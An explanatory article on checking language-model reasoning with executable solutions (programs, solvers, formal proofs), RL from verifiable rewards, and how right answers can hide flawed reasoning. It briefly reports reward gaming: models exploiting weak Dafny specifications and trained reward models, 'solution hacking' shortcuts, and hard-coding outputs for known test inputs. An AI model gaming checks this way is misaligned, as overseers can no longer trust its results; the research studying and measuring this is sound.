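# Checking a Model's Reasoning with Executable Solutions

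## Reasoning traces, final answers and executable solutions

An executable solution is an answer to a problem in a form that a machine can run or check. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write Python programs and formal proofs as well as English. A reader has to judge whether an English answer is right, but a program can be run by an interpreter, the software that carries out its instructions. The program's output does not depend on how persuasive the model's explanation sounds.

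Researchers often score a model's mathematics by its final answer alone, but a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. This is partly why there is interest in executable solutions. Most work on them concerns mathematics, logic, planning and optimization (finding the best choice under constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule), because machines can already handle such problems once someone has stated them precisely.

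### Basic terms

A reasoning trace is the series of steps a model writes on the way to its answer. Suppose Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A trace might be "Two cans of three make six, and five plus six is eleven." A trace in ordinary prose is usually called a chain of thought. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "trace" more broadly, for any object that stores the intermediate reasoning, including a program. They distinguish the trace from the executor, which is whatever turns the trace into an answer. For Roger's tennis balls, the executor could be the model itself, writing "11" as its next word, or a Python interpreter adding two variables.

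Final-answer matching marks a solution right if its last answer equals a stored reference answer, whatever reasoning precedes it. This requires a rule for which answers count as equal, since "1/2" and "0.5" are different strings for the same number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit that tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answers. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites, and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

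The executable solution to Roger's problem is a three-line program that sets `tennis_balls` to 5, sets `bought_balls` to 2 * 3, and adds the two.

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a solution. One example is a final-answer matcher. Another is an interpreter running a unit test, which checks that code returns the expected output for a given input. For instance, a test might give a sorting program the list 3, 1, 2 and accept the program if it returns 1, 2, 3. A second language model can also be a verifier when prompted to judge the first model's response. Verifiers make mistakes, and each one checks only part of what a reader might care about.

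### The perimeter of a square

The running example is the question "What is the perimeter of a square of side 4?" The reference answer is 16. Two solutions follow.

| Written solution | Program | Program's output | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A square has four equal sides, so the perimeter is 4 × 4 = 16. | `s = 4; answer = 4*s` | 16 | 16 |
| The perimeter is the side times itself, so it is 4 × 4 = 16. | `s = 4; answer = s*s` | 16 | 16 |

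The solution in the bottom row computes the area instead of the perimeter, but its final answer is still correct because both are 16 for a square of side 4. Final-answer matching accepts both rows, and both programs run without error.

Both written solutions contain the calculation "4 × 4 = 16", and only the surrounding words show whether the first 4 is the number of sides or the length of one. The programs make the difference explicit, because one multiplies the side length by four and the other multiplies it by itself. For positive lengths, the two formulas agree only at s = 4. Writing the solution as a program therefore allows a further check to catch the mistake, although running it once on the original question does not.

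### Programs, solver models and formal proofs

The most common executable solution is a program, which lists operations in the order the interpreter should carry them out. If someone has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, the program finds how much is left by multiplying five by three and subtracting the result from 23. The model chooses these steps, and the interpreter does the arithmetic.

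A model can instead write down what must be true and leave the steps to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. This description is called a solver model, where "model" means a mathematical description of a problem, as in "economic model". *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the toy problem of finding x − 2 under the constraints x + y = 3 and x − y = 1. The solver finds x = 2 and y = 1 without instructions on which equation to rearrange first, so the answer is 0. For the square, the constraints would be that each of the four sides equals 4 and that P, the value to find, equals their sum.

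Ye and colleagues explain the difference by dividing the work into parsing the problem, planning the steps and executing them. In a chain of thought, the language model does all three. When it writes a program, it parses and plans, and the interpreter executes. When it uses a solver, it only parses, and the solver does the rest. In their tests, the solver's advantage depended heavily on the problem. On school word problems whose human solutions involve systems of equations, accuracy was 69.4% with a solver and 43.4% with programs. On the general collection those problems came from, the two were about level, at 71.8% and 72.7%. A solver can also report that the constraints contradict each other or leave several answers open, which an ordinary interpreter would not detect.

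Ye and colleagues can guarantee only that the answer is correct given the constraints the model wrote. If a model misread "perimeter" and wrote P = side × side for a square with sides of length 4, the solver would still return 16.

Commercial optimization uses a similar method with larger solvers. In *Solver-Informed RL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) have a language model read a business problem, write down its objective and constraints, and then write code that passes them to a solver such as Gurobi. The solver shows whether the code is valid, whether any choice satisfies all the constraints at once, and what the best attainable value is. It can also export the mathematical model as a separate file, so a checker can inspect more than the final number, such as how many variables of each type there are and whether the code maximizes or minimizes. In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems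 from Solver Outcomes*, Guan (2026) applies the same general method with three different solvers, without building a new set of training examples for each.

Formal proofs are the strictest kind of executable solution. The model writes a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of the logic. For the square, the model could define the perimeter as 4*s, where s is the side length, state that the perimeter for side 4 equals 16, and prove it in one line. The checker would also accept a one-line proof if the definition were wrongly written as s*s, because 4*4 is also 16. Gupta and Joshi note that Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

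Dafny, a related tool, is a programming language built for verifying programs. Its code comes with a specification, a precise statement of what a correct solution must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models on Dafny problems and raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended program.

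### How calculation moved to the interpreter

Researchers in this field first used executable solutions to get the arithmetic right. By 2022 they had found that language models solved word problems better when the prompt included a few worked examples with the steps written out. Even with these examples, the models often set up a problem correctly but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

In November of that year Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, replaced the prose steps in those examples with lines of Python. They also left out the final answers, since running the program would produce them. With Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, the change raised the score on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, from 65.6% to 72.0%. The difference was larger when they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The score fell to 23.1% with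 prose reasoning, but only to 61.2% with programs. Gao and colleagues compared the prose traces for 25 of these questions with the traces for the original versions. In 16 cases the steps were nearly identical, and the model had failed at the arithmetic.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, reached the same design in the same month. They argue in part that a model that gets each addition right nine times in ten has a less than 1% chance of getting fifty in a row right, whereas a loop of a few lines does all fifty correctly. Across five sets of mathematical word problems and three of financial questions, programs scored about 12 percentage points higher than prose on average. They also tried keeping the prose and correcting its equations afterwards with a calculator. On GSM8K this raised the score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs. They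 attributed the small gain to the rigid way the calculator step had to extract equations from the text.

These comparisons changed two things at once, the form of the trace and the executor, so they could not say which had helped. Tong and colleagues separated them. They gave six models 40 kinds of algorithmic task, such as sorting, graph problems and long arithmetic, and obtained answers by three routes:

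- reasoning in prose: 17.21% correct
- writing a program and then working through it in text, without running it: 17.37%
- running that same program in Python: 48.84%

On these tasks, nearly all of the gain came from running the code in an interpreter, and reasoning in code added almost nothing by itself. The six models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or older, and stronger models may well be better at tracing code in text. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a higher score with programs as evidence that a model reasons better when it writes code.

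### Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards

PAL and Program of Thoughts changed only the prompt. More recent systems use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to work with an interpreter. The model attempts a problem and receives a numerical reward, and its parameters are adjusted to make high-reward attempts more likely. In earlier practice, the reward came from a second model trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3*, a 2024 report on training open language models, replaced this second model with a simple check and introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". For GSM8K, *Tulu 3* extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the stored answer. The reward is a fixed amount for a match and zero otherwise. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

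A reward of 1 means little without knowing how hard the problem was. The standard remedy used to be a further network that estimates the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped this network and had the model attempt each question many times, using the average reward of the group as the baseline. The method has the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Each attempt receives a score, its "advantage":

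advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model attempts one question 16 times, and four attempts earn a reward of 1 while twelve earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each successful attempt an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training pushes the model strongly towards the few attempts that worked. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

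The best-known use of this recipe is *DeepSeek-R1*, by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025). The reward came from matching an answer in a fixed format for mathematics and from running test cases for programming, with a further reward for laying out the response in the required form. The company deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. It also avoided trained reward models for these tasks because it had found that the model under training learned to exploit them. With 16 attempts per question, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

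The formula does not account for how an attempt earned its reward. If the square question were in the training set and graded by final-answer matching, training would reinforce an attempt that computed s*s exactly as much as one that computed 4*s.

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) brought the interpreter into this kind of training. The model reasons in prose and can write code at any point. After each piece of code, generation pauses while a sandbox (an isolated environment in which code can do no damage) runs it, and the output, including any error messages, goes back into the trace. The model then continues, writing more code if needed, until it gives an answer. Before the reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues trained the model on worked solutions in which they had replaced hand calculation with code and its results. They discarded solutions with a wrong final answer. During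 training, they excluded the interpreter's output from the text the model learns to produce, because the model had not written it.

On the 2024 AIME, their model reached 67.0% after 400 training steps, while the same base model trained to reason in text only reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps. Training on the worked solutions alone gave 40.9%, so most of the improvement over text came from reinforcement learning with the interpreter. By the end of reinforcement learning, about 98% of responses contained code, and the average response was 40% shorter than at the start. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) builds on this design, using GRPO to compare attempts.

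ReTool's reasoning traces mix prose with executable code, but the reward depends only on the final answer. A response earns +1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference and −1 otherwise. Feng and colleagues chose not to reward code for running because they wanted to discourage the model from earning reward without solving the problem and to leave it free to find its own methods. Working code still tended to accompany correct answers. The last piece of code ran successfully in nearly all correct responses, while its success rate in incorrect responses fell during training.

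## What a matching final answer does and does not show

Researchers score and reward models by the final answer because a program can check it in a fraction of a second, with no human help once someone has written the reference answer. Checking the full solution requires people with mathematical training, or a second model that makes mistakes of its own.

An answer that a rule-based matcher accepts is nearly always right. Gupta and Joshi report that such matchers have a precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) of at least 0.99 on mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such matcher accepted no wrong answers, while a language model acting as the judge had a false-acceptance rate of 33.6%.

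Guessing accounts for very few right answers when there are many possible answers. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose a model solves 20% of the questions and picks a number at random for the rest. Lucky guesses would make up about 0.4% of its right answers. On a test with four options per question, they would make up half.

A right final answer is some evidence of good reasoning. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of language models looked for defects in one model's solutions to the 2026 AIME. The panel found an average of 4.86 defects per solution when the final answer was wrong, 2.31 of them fatal to the argument, and 0.99 when it was right, 0.17 of them fatal. But checking the final answer cannot identify which right answers came from flawed reasoning.

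### How wrong steps reach a right answer

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a false positive as a solution that has the correct final answer but contains errors or lacks logical validity. Google researchers had already estimated in 2022 that about 8% of the correct answers their Minerva model gave on the MATH benchmark were false positives, but that model is long out of date.

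Wang and colleagues had people read solutions step by step and look for four kinds of error. Their examples show how each can end in the right answer:

- **A jump in reasoning.** Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote seven headings such as "Simplify the formula", did no calculation under any of them, and then gave the correct answer, 245.
- **A logical error.** A model had to find the largest possible value of a sum. It assumed particular values for a function at three points, never explained why those values would give the maximum, and got the correct 17.
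- **A calculation error.** A model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It worked the sum out as 3.32, when it is really about 3.85. The whole-number part is 3 either way.
- **A conceptual error.** A model misread the definition of an enormous tower of powers and made the tower too short. The question asked only for the last digit, which is 6 for both towers.

The annotators could overlook small slips that did not affect the answer, and they did not count mistakes that the model noticed and corrected.

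The false positive rate is the fraction of solutions with right answers that have flawed reasoning. Wang and colleagues measured it for general Llama models and for Qwen2.5-Math models, which Alibaba trained for mathematics. The largest Qwen model's rate rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, from MATH to AIME to the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. On the AIME, the Llama models had higher rates than the Qwen models. Even the Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a higher rate than the Qwen model with 1.5 billion, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

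Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 AIME problems. The version trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone had a false positive rate of 25.9% (7 of 27 right answers), against 16.0% (4 of 25) for the standard version. They suggest that the answer-only reward may be responsible, but these numbers are too small to settle the question.

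A model trained to reason at length before answering did much better. Among 69 correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the annotators found 2 with errors in the final write-up, and in both cases the longer reasoning before the write-up was correct. For this model, they checked only the write-ups for false positives, and many write-ups left out so much detail that the steps were hard to verify.

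### Why many attempts make it worse

Researchers often let a model attempt each problem N times and count the problem as solved if any attempt gives the right answer. This measure, pass@N, is meant to show what the model could achieve if its best attempt were always chosen.

It also gives flawed reasoning N chances to succeed. If a model cannot properly solve a problem but has a 1% chance per attempt of stumbling on the answer, the chance that at least one of N attempts matches is

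1 − (1 − 0.01)^N

If a random guess has a 1% chance of matching the correct answer, the chance that at least one of 256 independent guesses matches is 92%. A large answer space also gives little protection when there are many attempts. Guessing random integers from 0 to 999 would produce the correct answer to about 64% of AIME problems within 1,024 attempts per problem.

Wang and colleagues compared pass@N with best-of-N, in which a separate model scores the N solutions and only the top-scoring one counts. Pass@N was far higher when they checked only final answers, which suggested that the model produced many good solutions that the scorer failed to pick. The gap was considerably smaller when people checked the reasoning. Much of the apparent room for improvement consisted of false positives, and even a perfect scorer could not have found sound solutions among them.

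*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* makes the same point about code. If a check sometimes accepts wrong programs, drawing more samples does not lower the probability that it will accept a given wrong program. That probability limits the accuracy resampling can reach, however much computing power is available.

### Six kinds of flaw

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how these solutions go wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reward only for right final answers. Four annotators then examined four of its responses to each of 170 competition problems, discarding a few problems they could not judge. They sorted the flaws in responses with right answers into six types.

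| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, when the solution turns out to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Confused working, followed by the correct x = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
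| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of x = 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In a miracle step, the correct answer appears to come from somewhere other than the working. Mang and colleagues tested this by making the model give a final answer without any reasoning and collecting its 64 most likely candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For an AIME problem, 64 different numbers chosen at random would include the correct answer about 6% of the time.

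The right answer was among the candidates 83% of the time on problems where the model produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorized some answers from its training text and jumped to them when its derivation failed. They acknowledge that the link is only a correlation, and that the model may also have used features of a question to narrow down the plausible answers. The taxonomy contains only 21 miracle steps, so the comparison probably rests on few problems.

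### Stronger models

Mang and colleagues also tried four of the leading models of 2025 on a set of 32 questions. They selected these questions because the small Qwen model had reached the right answer to each at least once in 32 attempts, but only ever by flawed reasoning. Each model answered each question once, and people judged the results. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning was:

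- GPT-5: 4 of 29
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8 of 27
- Claude Sonnet 4: 11 of 26
- o4-mini: 12 of 25

Because of how the questions were selected, these rates cannot be generalized to all mathematics problems. The o4-mini figure may also be too high, because that model wrote very terse solutions and the annotators could not always tell whether it had left a step out of the written solution or never done it. The test does show that stronger models could make the same mistakes. On one question, about two rectangles with four corners on a line, every model overlooked some of the possible orders of those corners.

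*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions not chosen for producing flawed solutions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many subjects. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. Finding such steps is difficult even for experts. The human and AI reviewers agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79.3% of cases, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions.

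They then had eight language models look for errors in the solutions, with and without the correct answer. With the answer, the models flagged about 30 percentage points more of the wrong-answer solutions. The answer did not detectably help with the 24 flawed solutions that had right answers, where the share flagged fell by 8 points, with a confidence interval from −20 to +3. When the researchers presented a solution's wrong answer as the certified correct one, the share flagged fell by 66 points. A matching answer can therefore mislead a reviewer who is checking the reasoning.

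Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. Between 8.2% and 44.1% of the right answers from a range of frontier models came from "solution hacking", or using a shortcut such as guessing or numerical search instead of the skill the question was testing. The share rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Their automatic judge caught only 61% of the cases that human experts identified, so they regard these figures as lower bounds.

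However, their definition also covers some sound solutions. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It tried primes of about the right size until the product matched, a kind of search that code makes even easier. A number has only one factorization into primes, so the match proves that the answer is correct, even though the model avoided the number theory that the question was meant to test.

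### Rewarding the reasoning

Mang and colleagues then trained the small Qwen model with a reward for its reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. A rubric might give points for checking that a divisor is not zero or for covering every case, and it had to be fair to any valid method. They then trained another 4-billion-parameter model to mark solutions against these rubrics, using marks from Gemini as examples. This second model's mark replaced the all-or-nothing reward for the final answer, while the rest of the training setup stayed the same.

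On the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one solution that had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The gap between this share and ordinary pass@N shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to the longer and more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small mistakes.

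The size of the improvement is uncertain. The counts of each flaw leave out solutions that Gemini had given full marks, so they omit flaws that the marking schemes could not detect. Gemini also wrote the schemes, supplied the example marks and judged the final results. People checked some of its judgements and found that Gemini caught 295 of 304 flawed solutions but also flagged 93 of 555 sound ones. Gemini showed no sign of favouring the rubric-trained model.

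The human labels from that check suggest a smaller change in the false positive rate. Annotators judged the solutions flawed for 152 of the original model's 403 right answers (38%) and 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%). The new reward seems to have produced more sound solutions without greatly reducing the number of flawed ones.

### Right answers that a matcher rejects

Matchers more often make the opposite mistake of rejecting a right answer because of how it is written. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based matchers accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

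That last figure looks much worse than the others because it is a share of the rejections. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the matcher rejects the 20 wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, then 8 of its 28 rejections, or 29%, are mistakes.

The reasons a checker rejects an equivalent answer are often trivial. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the audit described in the previous section, started from 4,990 reference answers and found acceptance rates from 53.8% to 95.2% for equivalent rewrites. For the default configuration of one widely used library, spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. That configuration could accept an expression and then reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Real models produce these variations less often than Xin's test did, so the acceptance rates do not translate directly into errors on a benchmark.

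Xin also found a matcher that accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000. An answer that was off by one passed whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and failed otherwise.

Better software can remove some of these problems. In examples from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a strict script failed on differences in punctuation or in the box around the answer. A more careful library handled these simple differences but had trouble with answers containing several separate ranges. OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, was more flexible but also gave credit for sets that were only partly correct.

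A matcher can't correct for a wrong reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved one of those 16 questions correctly would have lost the point.

### Flaws that make no difference to the answer

Some evidence suggests that many of these flaws are harmless. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how the steps in a trace depend on one another, found that more than 80% of the mistaken steps in traces from two long-reasoning models, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, did not lead to any conclusion. A model can make a mistake while trying an idea, abandon the idea, and still give a valid argument. The 24 flawed physics solutions may include cases like this, because Yeadon and colleagues labelled the first false step in each solution without judging whether the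 answer depended on it.

The reported rates also depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. Yeadon and colleagues count any false statement but not a missing proof. An auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tells a model to treat skipped steps as flaws. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scores the reasoning in each trace and counts anything below 0.8 as flawed. By that standard, 50% to 69% of the right answers from three small models came with flawed reasoning. Such figures do not measure the share of answers that were right by luck.

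But the reply does not cover every case, as a pair of solutions from Mang and colleagues shows. In the problem, a point goes through six rounds. Each round reflects it in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model trained on final answers mistook the six rounds for six single operations, so it undid only two rounds. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because any two consecutive rounds cancel out. The rubric-trained model worked out that two rounds cancel, correctly concluded that six do as well, and then miscalculated one coordinate while double-checking.

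Both solutions contain an error, so a strict reader would mark both as false positives. The error in the rubric-trained model's solution is harmless, because deleting the faulty double-check leaves a complete argument. But the other solution depends on a coincidence and would fail for most other processes. Similarly, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer of 1/4, but cancelling the 2s in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

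A model can reach the right answer by a wrong method. If it multiplies the side of a square by itself to find the perimeter, it gets the correct answer, 16, for a side of 4. The error doesn't matter to someone who only needs that perimeter. It does matter for a benchmark score, which is supposed to indicate how the model will do on other questions, because for a square of side 5 the same method gives 25 instead of 20.

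## What running a solution adds to the check

A program that computes the perimeter of a square can easily be rerun with a different side length. The mistaken formula s*s gives the correct answer of 16 for a side of 4, but for a side of 5 it gives 25 instead of 20. A machine can therefore detect the mistake without anyone reading the solution, as long as somebody knows the right answer for the new side.

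### Four gains over prose

An interpreter computes a program's output from its written steps alone. In a prose solution, the last line need not follow from the lines above it, so a confused derivation can end in x = 1003 through a miracle step.

*TRUE* (2026) applies this idea to explanations. A model writes out operations and variables, but no intermediate numbers and no final answer. An independent executor then receives the steps without the original problem, and the explanation passes if the executor recovers the correct answer. Without the ban on numbers, the executor could copy the answer. A program can likewise hard-code its answer, as in `answer = 16`, and its output will still follow from its steps. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), a benchmark in which models return a formula or a construction as a Python function,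 forbids hard-coded constants for a similar reason. It uses a language model to spot them, so part of the check again depends on a fallible judge.

Running the program also removes the model's own calculation errors. The model that worked out ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.32 would have got about 3.85 from an interpreter. Executors also make some errors. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004 by default, which fails a test for exact equality with 0.3. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) lists some worse cases. When given the task of minimizing x subject to x = 1 and x = 2, version 4.2 of Mathematica, a widely used mathematics package, returned 2, although no number satisfies both constraints.

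A third gain is that people and programs can inspect the intermediate values. Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, ran Python programs under a debugging tool that recorded each executed line and the values of the variables. A language model then translated these records into prose reasoning for use as training material. OpenAI's o3 checked a sample and judged the intermediate steps correct in 91.5% of the translations, compared with 73.0% of the explanations that the translating model had written without a record. One of those explanations got the rearrangements of the letters "hrf" wrong but still reached the right output. The other 8.5% of translations suggest that translating can introduce errors, although o3 may have misjudged some cases.

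A record of values is useful only to a reader who knows what the values should be. For the square, both programs set `s` to 4 and then `answer` to 16, so their records are the same.

The last gain is that a program can run again with a different side length, which exposes s*s. A prose solution for a side of 4 covers only that square. Rerunning works only if the program treats the side as an input. If the model wrote `answer = 4*4`, there is no input to change, and the two methods look the same again.

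### Levels of check

These gains support several checks. People often call all of them "verifying" a solution, but they rule out different errors and require very different amounts of work.

| Check | What a pass rules out | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program runs | Crashes, endless loops, output in the wrong form | An interpreter and a time limit | Usually seconds of computing |
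| Its output equals the reported answer | A reported answer that the program does not produce | A rule for which answers count as equal | Almost nothing more |
| Its output equals the reference answer | A wrong result on the original question | A correct reference answer | Someone must solve the problem once |
| Its parts pass tests | Errors in a part that the tests happen to trigger | A division into parts, with expected behaviour for each | Someone must write tests for each problem |
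| It is right on new inputs | Methods that fail on any of the inputs tried | A program that accepts inputs, and the right outputs | More runs, and a source of right outputs |
| A proof shows that it meets a specification | Any violation of the specification, on every input it covers | A formal specification and a proof | Often expert work, or a great deal of computing |

Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, report most of these levels separately. They divide each problem into subquestions, ask the model for a Python function for each one that calls for code, and run hidden tests on the functions, giving each function five seconds to run. Because a test can be wrong or too weak, they confirmed that a reference solution passed the tests for each problem and that deliberately faulty versions failed. They still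 describe this as a limited filter.

A constructed example shows how little the two easiest checks establish. The problem is to find the probability that nⁿ + 50 and n + 1 have no common factor greater than 1, where n is a whole number chosen at random from 1 to 2023! (the product of all the whole numbers up to 2023). Modulo n + 1, n is equivalent to −1, so nⁿ is equivalent to 1 when n is even and −1 when n is odd. The condition is therefore that n + 1 shares no factor greater than 1 with 51 when n is even, or with 49 when n is odd. The correct program handles both cases and gets 265/357, or about 0.74. The faulty program uses 49 for every n and gets 6/7, or about 0.86.

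Both programs run, and each one's output matches the answer reported with it, so both pass the program-answer agreement check. That check would catch a model that wrote a good program and then ignored the result, but it misses the faulty program here. Comparing that program's output with the reference answer reveals the error. Testing the even branch at n = 2 also reveals it, because the original expression gives the greatest common factor of 54 and 3, which is 3, while the faulty shortcut gives the greatest common factor of 3 and 49, which is 1.

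Passing a lower row of the table does not imply passing every row above it. Suppose a question asks for the total perimeter of two squares, with sides 4 and 5. A program might contain correct functions for perimeter and addition but use the side of 4 twice. Both functions pass every test, but the program returns 32 instead of 36. Conversely, a perimeter function that computes s*s is wrong but still gives the right answer for a side of 4. A program can also be correct on every input and still fail the agreement check because the model miscopies its output into the final answer.

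Liu and Xie's results contain slight evidence of this, in small differences that a single pass rate would have hidden. They gave 400 problems to Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba. It got 210 final answers right (52.50%), and 208 of its solutions passed all the hidden tests (52.00%), but only 199 met every requirement at once (49.75%). At least two solutions therefore had the right answer without passing all the tests. Another nine passed all the tests but failed on the final answer, the agreement check or the prescribed format.

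A proof does not make the other checks redundant. *RePro* (2026), a system that rewrites benchmark problems and formally verifies their solutions, includes a separate step for extracting the answer from the proof. If a question asks for x + y, a valid proof may contain x = 3, y = 4 and x + y = 7, but only 7 is the answer.

### How far a few new inputs go

For simple formulas, testing a few new inputs gives very strong evidence of whether the formula is right. The two formulas for the square, 4s and s², differ by s(4 − s), which is zero only when s is 0 or 4, so a check at any other side length catches the mistake.

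The same reasoning applies to any two different polynomials in one variable, which are sums of multiples of powers of x, such as 3x² + x − 7. If neither polynomial contains a power higher than d, their difference is a polynomial that has at least one nonzero coefficient and no power higher than d. Such a polynomial equals zero for at most d values of x, so the two original polynomials agree on at most d inputs.

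If a tester draws one input uniformly at random from N different values, the chance of landing on a point of agreement is at most d/N. For k independent draws, the chance of missing the difference every time is

P(miss) ≤ (d/N)^k

With d = 2, N = 100 and k = 3, this is (2/100)³, or eight in a million. For the square, with whole-number sides from 1 to 100, the only unlucky draw is 4, so the actual chance is one in a million.

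DeMillo and Lipton (1978), in *A Probabilistic Remark on Algebraic Program Testing*, published an early form of this bound. The bound extends to polynomials in several variables and is now usually called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, after two of its other discoverers. Kim and Tan (2023), in *The Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, give a machine-checked proof of one version. The result is useful even when both formulas are known, because comparing them symbolically can be very slow, while evaluating them at random numbers takes little computation. As *testing polynomial equality* (2017) explains, a short expression can become exponentially long when multiplied out, and nobody knows a fast way to avoid this in general.

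The bound holds only if the tester knows that both formulas are polynomials and roughly how high their powers go. The test inputs must also be drawn at random, independently of the program. If a model had the three inputs in advance, it could write a formula that gave correct results for those inputs and no others.

The bound does not apply to general programs, because they can branch. Two polynomials that disagree anywhere disagree almost everywhere, but a program with an "if" can be wrong on a single input. For example, a program that returns 4*s for every side s except 73, where it returns 0, is wrong on only one input from 1 to 100, so three random draws from that range miss the error 97% of the time.

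If a program is wrong on a fraction q of the inputs, k random tests all miss the error with probability (1 − q)^k. If it is wrong on one input in a thousand, it takes 2,995 tests to bring that probability below 5%. The error in the faulty probability program above is easier to find. The program's shortcut gives the wrong verdict for 146 of every 714 consecutive values of n, or about 20%, so three random tests miss the error about half the time and ten miss it about 10% of the time. A tester who knew that the argument treats even and odd numbers differently would do better by choosing one of each, plus a few small values.

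### Coincidental correctness

Software engineers have long known that faulty programs can produce correct outputs, which they call coincidental correctness. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) lists three conditions for a test to expose a fault: the program must reach the faulty line, the line must make some value in the program wrong, and the wrong value must affect the output.

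Their example is a program that should return the middle of three numbers, but one line copies the second number when it should copy the first. On the inputs 3, 3, 5 the program runs that line, but no value becomes wrong because the first two numbers are equal. On 2, 1, 3 it returns 1 instead of 2. The square of side 4 is like 3, 3, 5, because the wrong formula runs but happens to produce the right number.

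In other cases a value becomes wrong, but the error disappears later. For example, the model that got 3.32 instead of 3.85 still got the correct 3 when it took the whole-number part. Abou Assi and colleagues describe this as a loss of information, which they measure by dividing the number of possible inputs to an operation by the number of possible outputs. Rounding a number or taking its last digit loses a lot of information, and answering a yes-or-no question loses even more because there are only two possible outputs.

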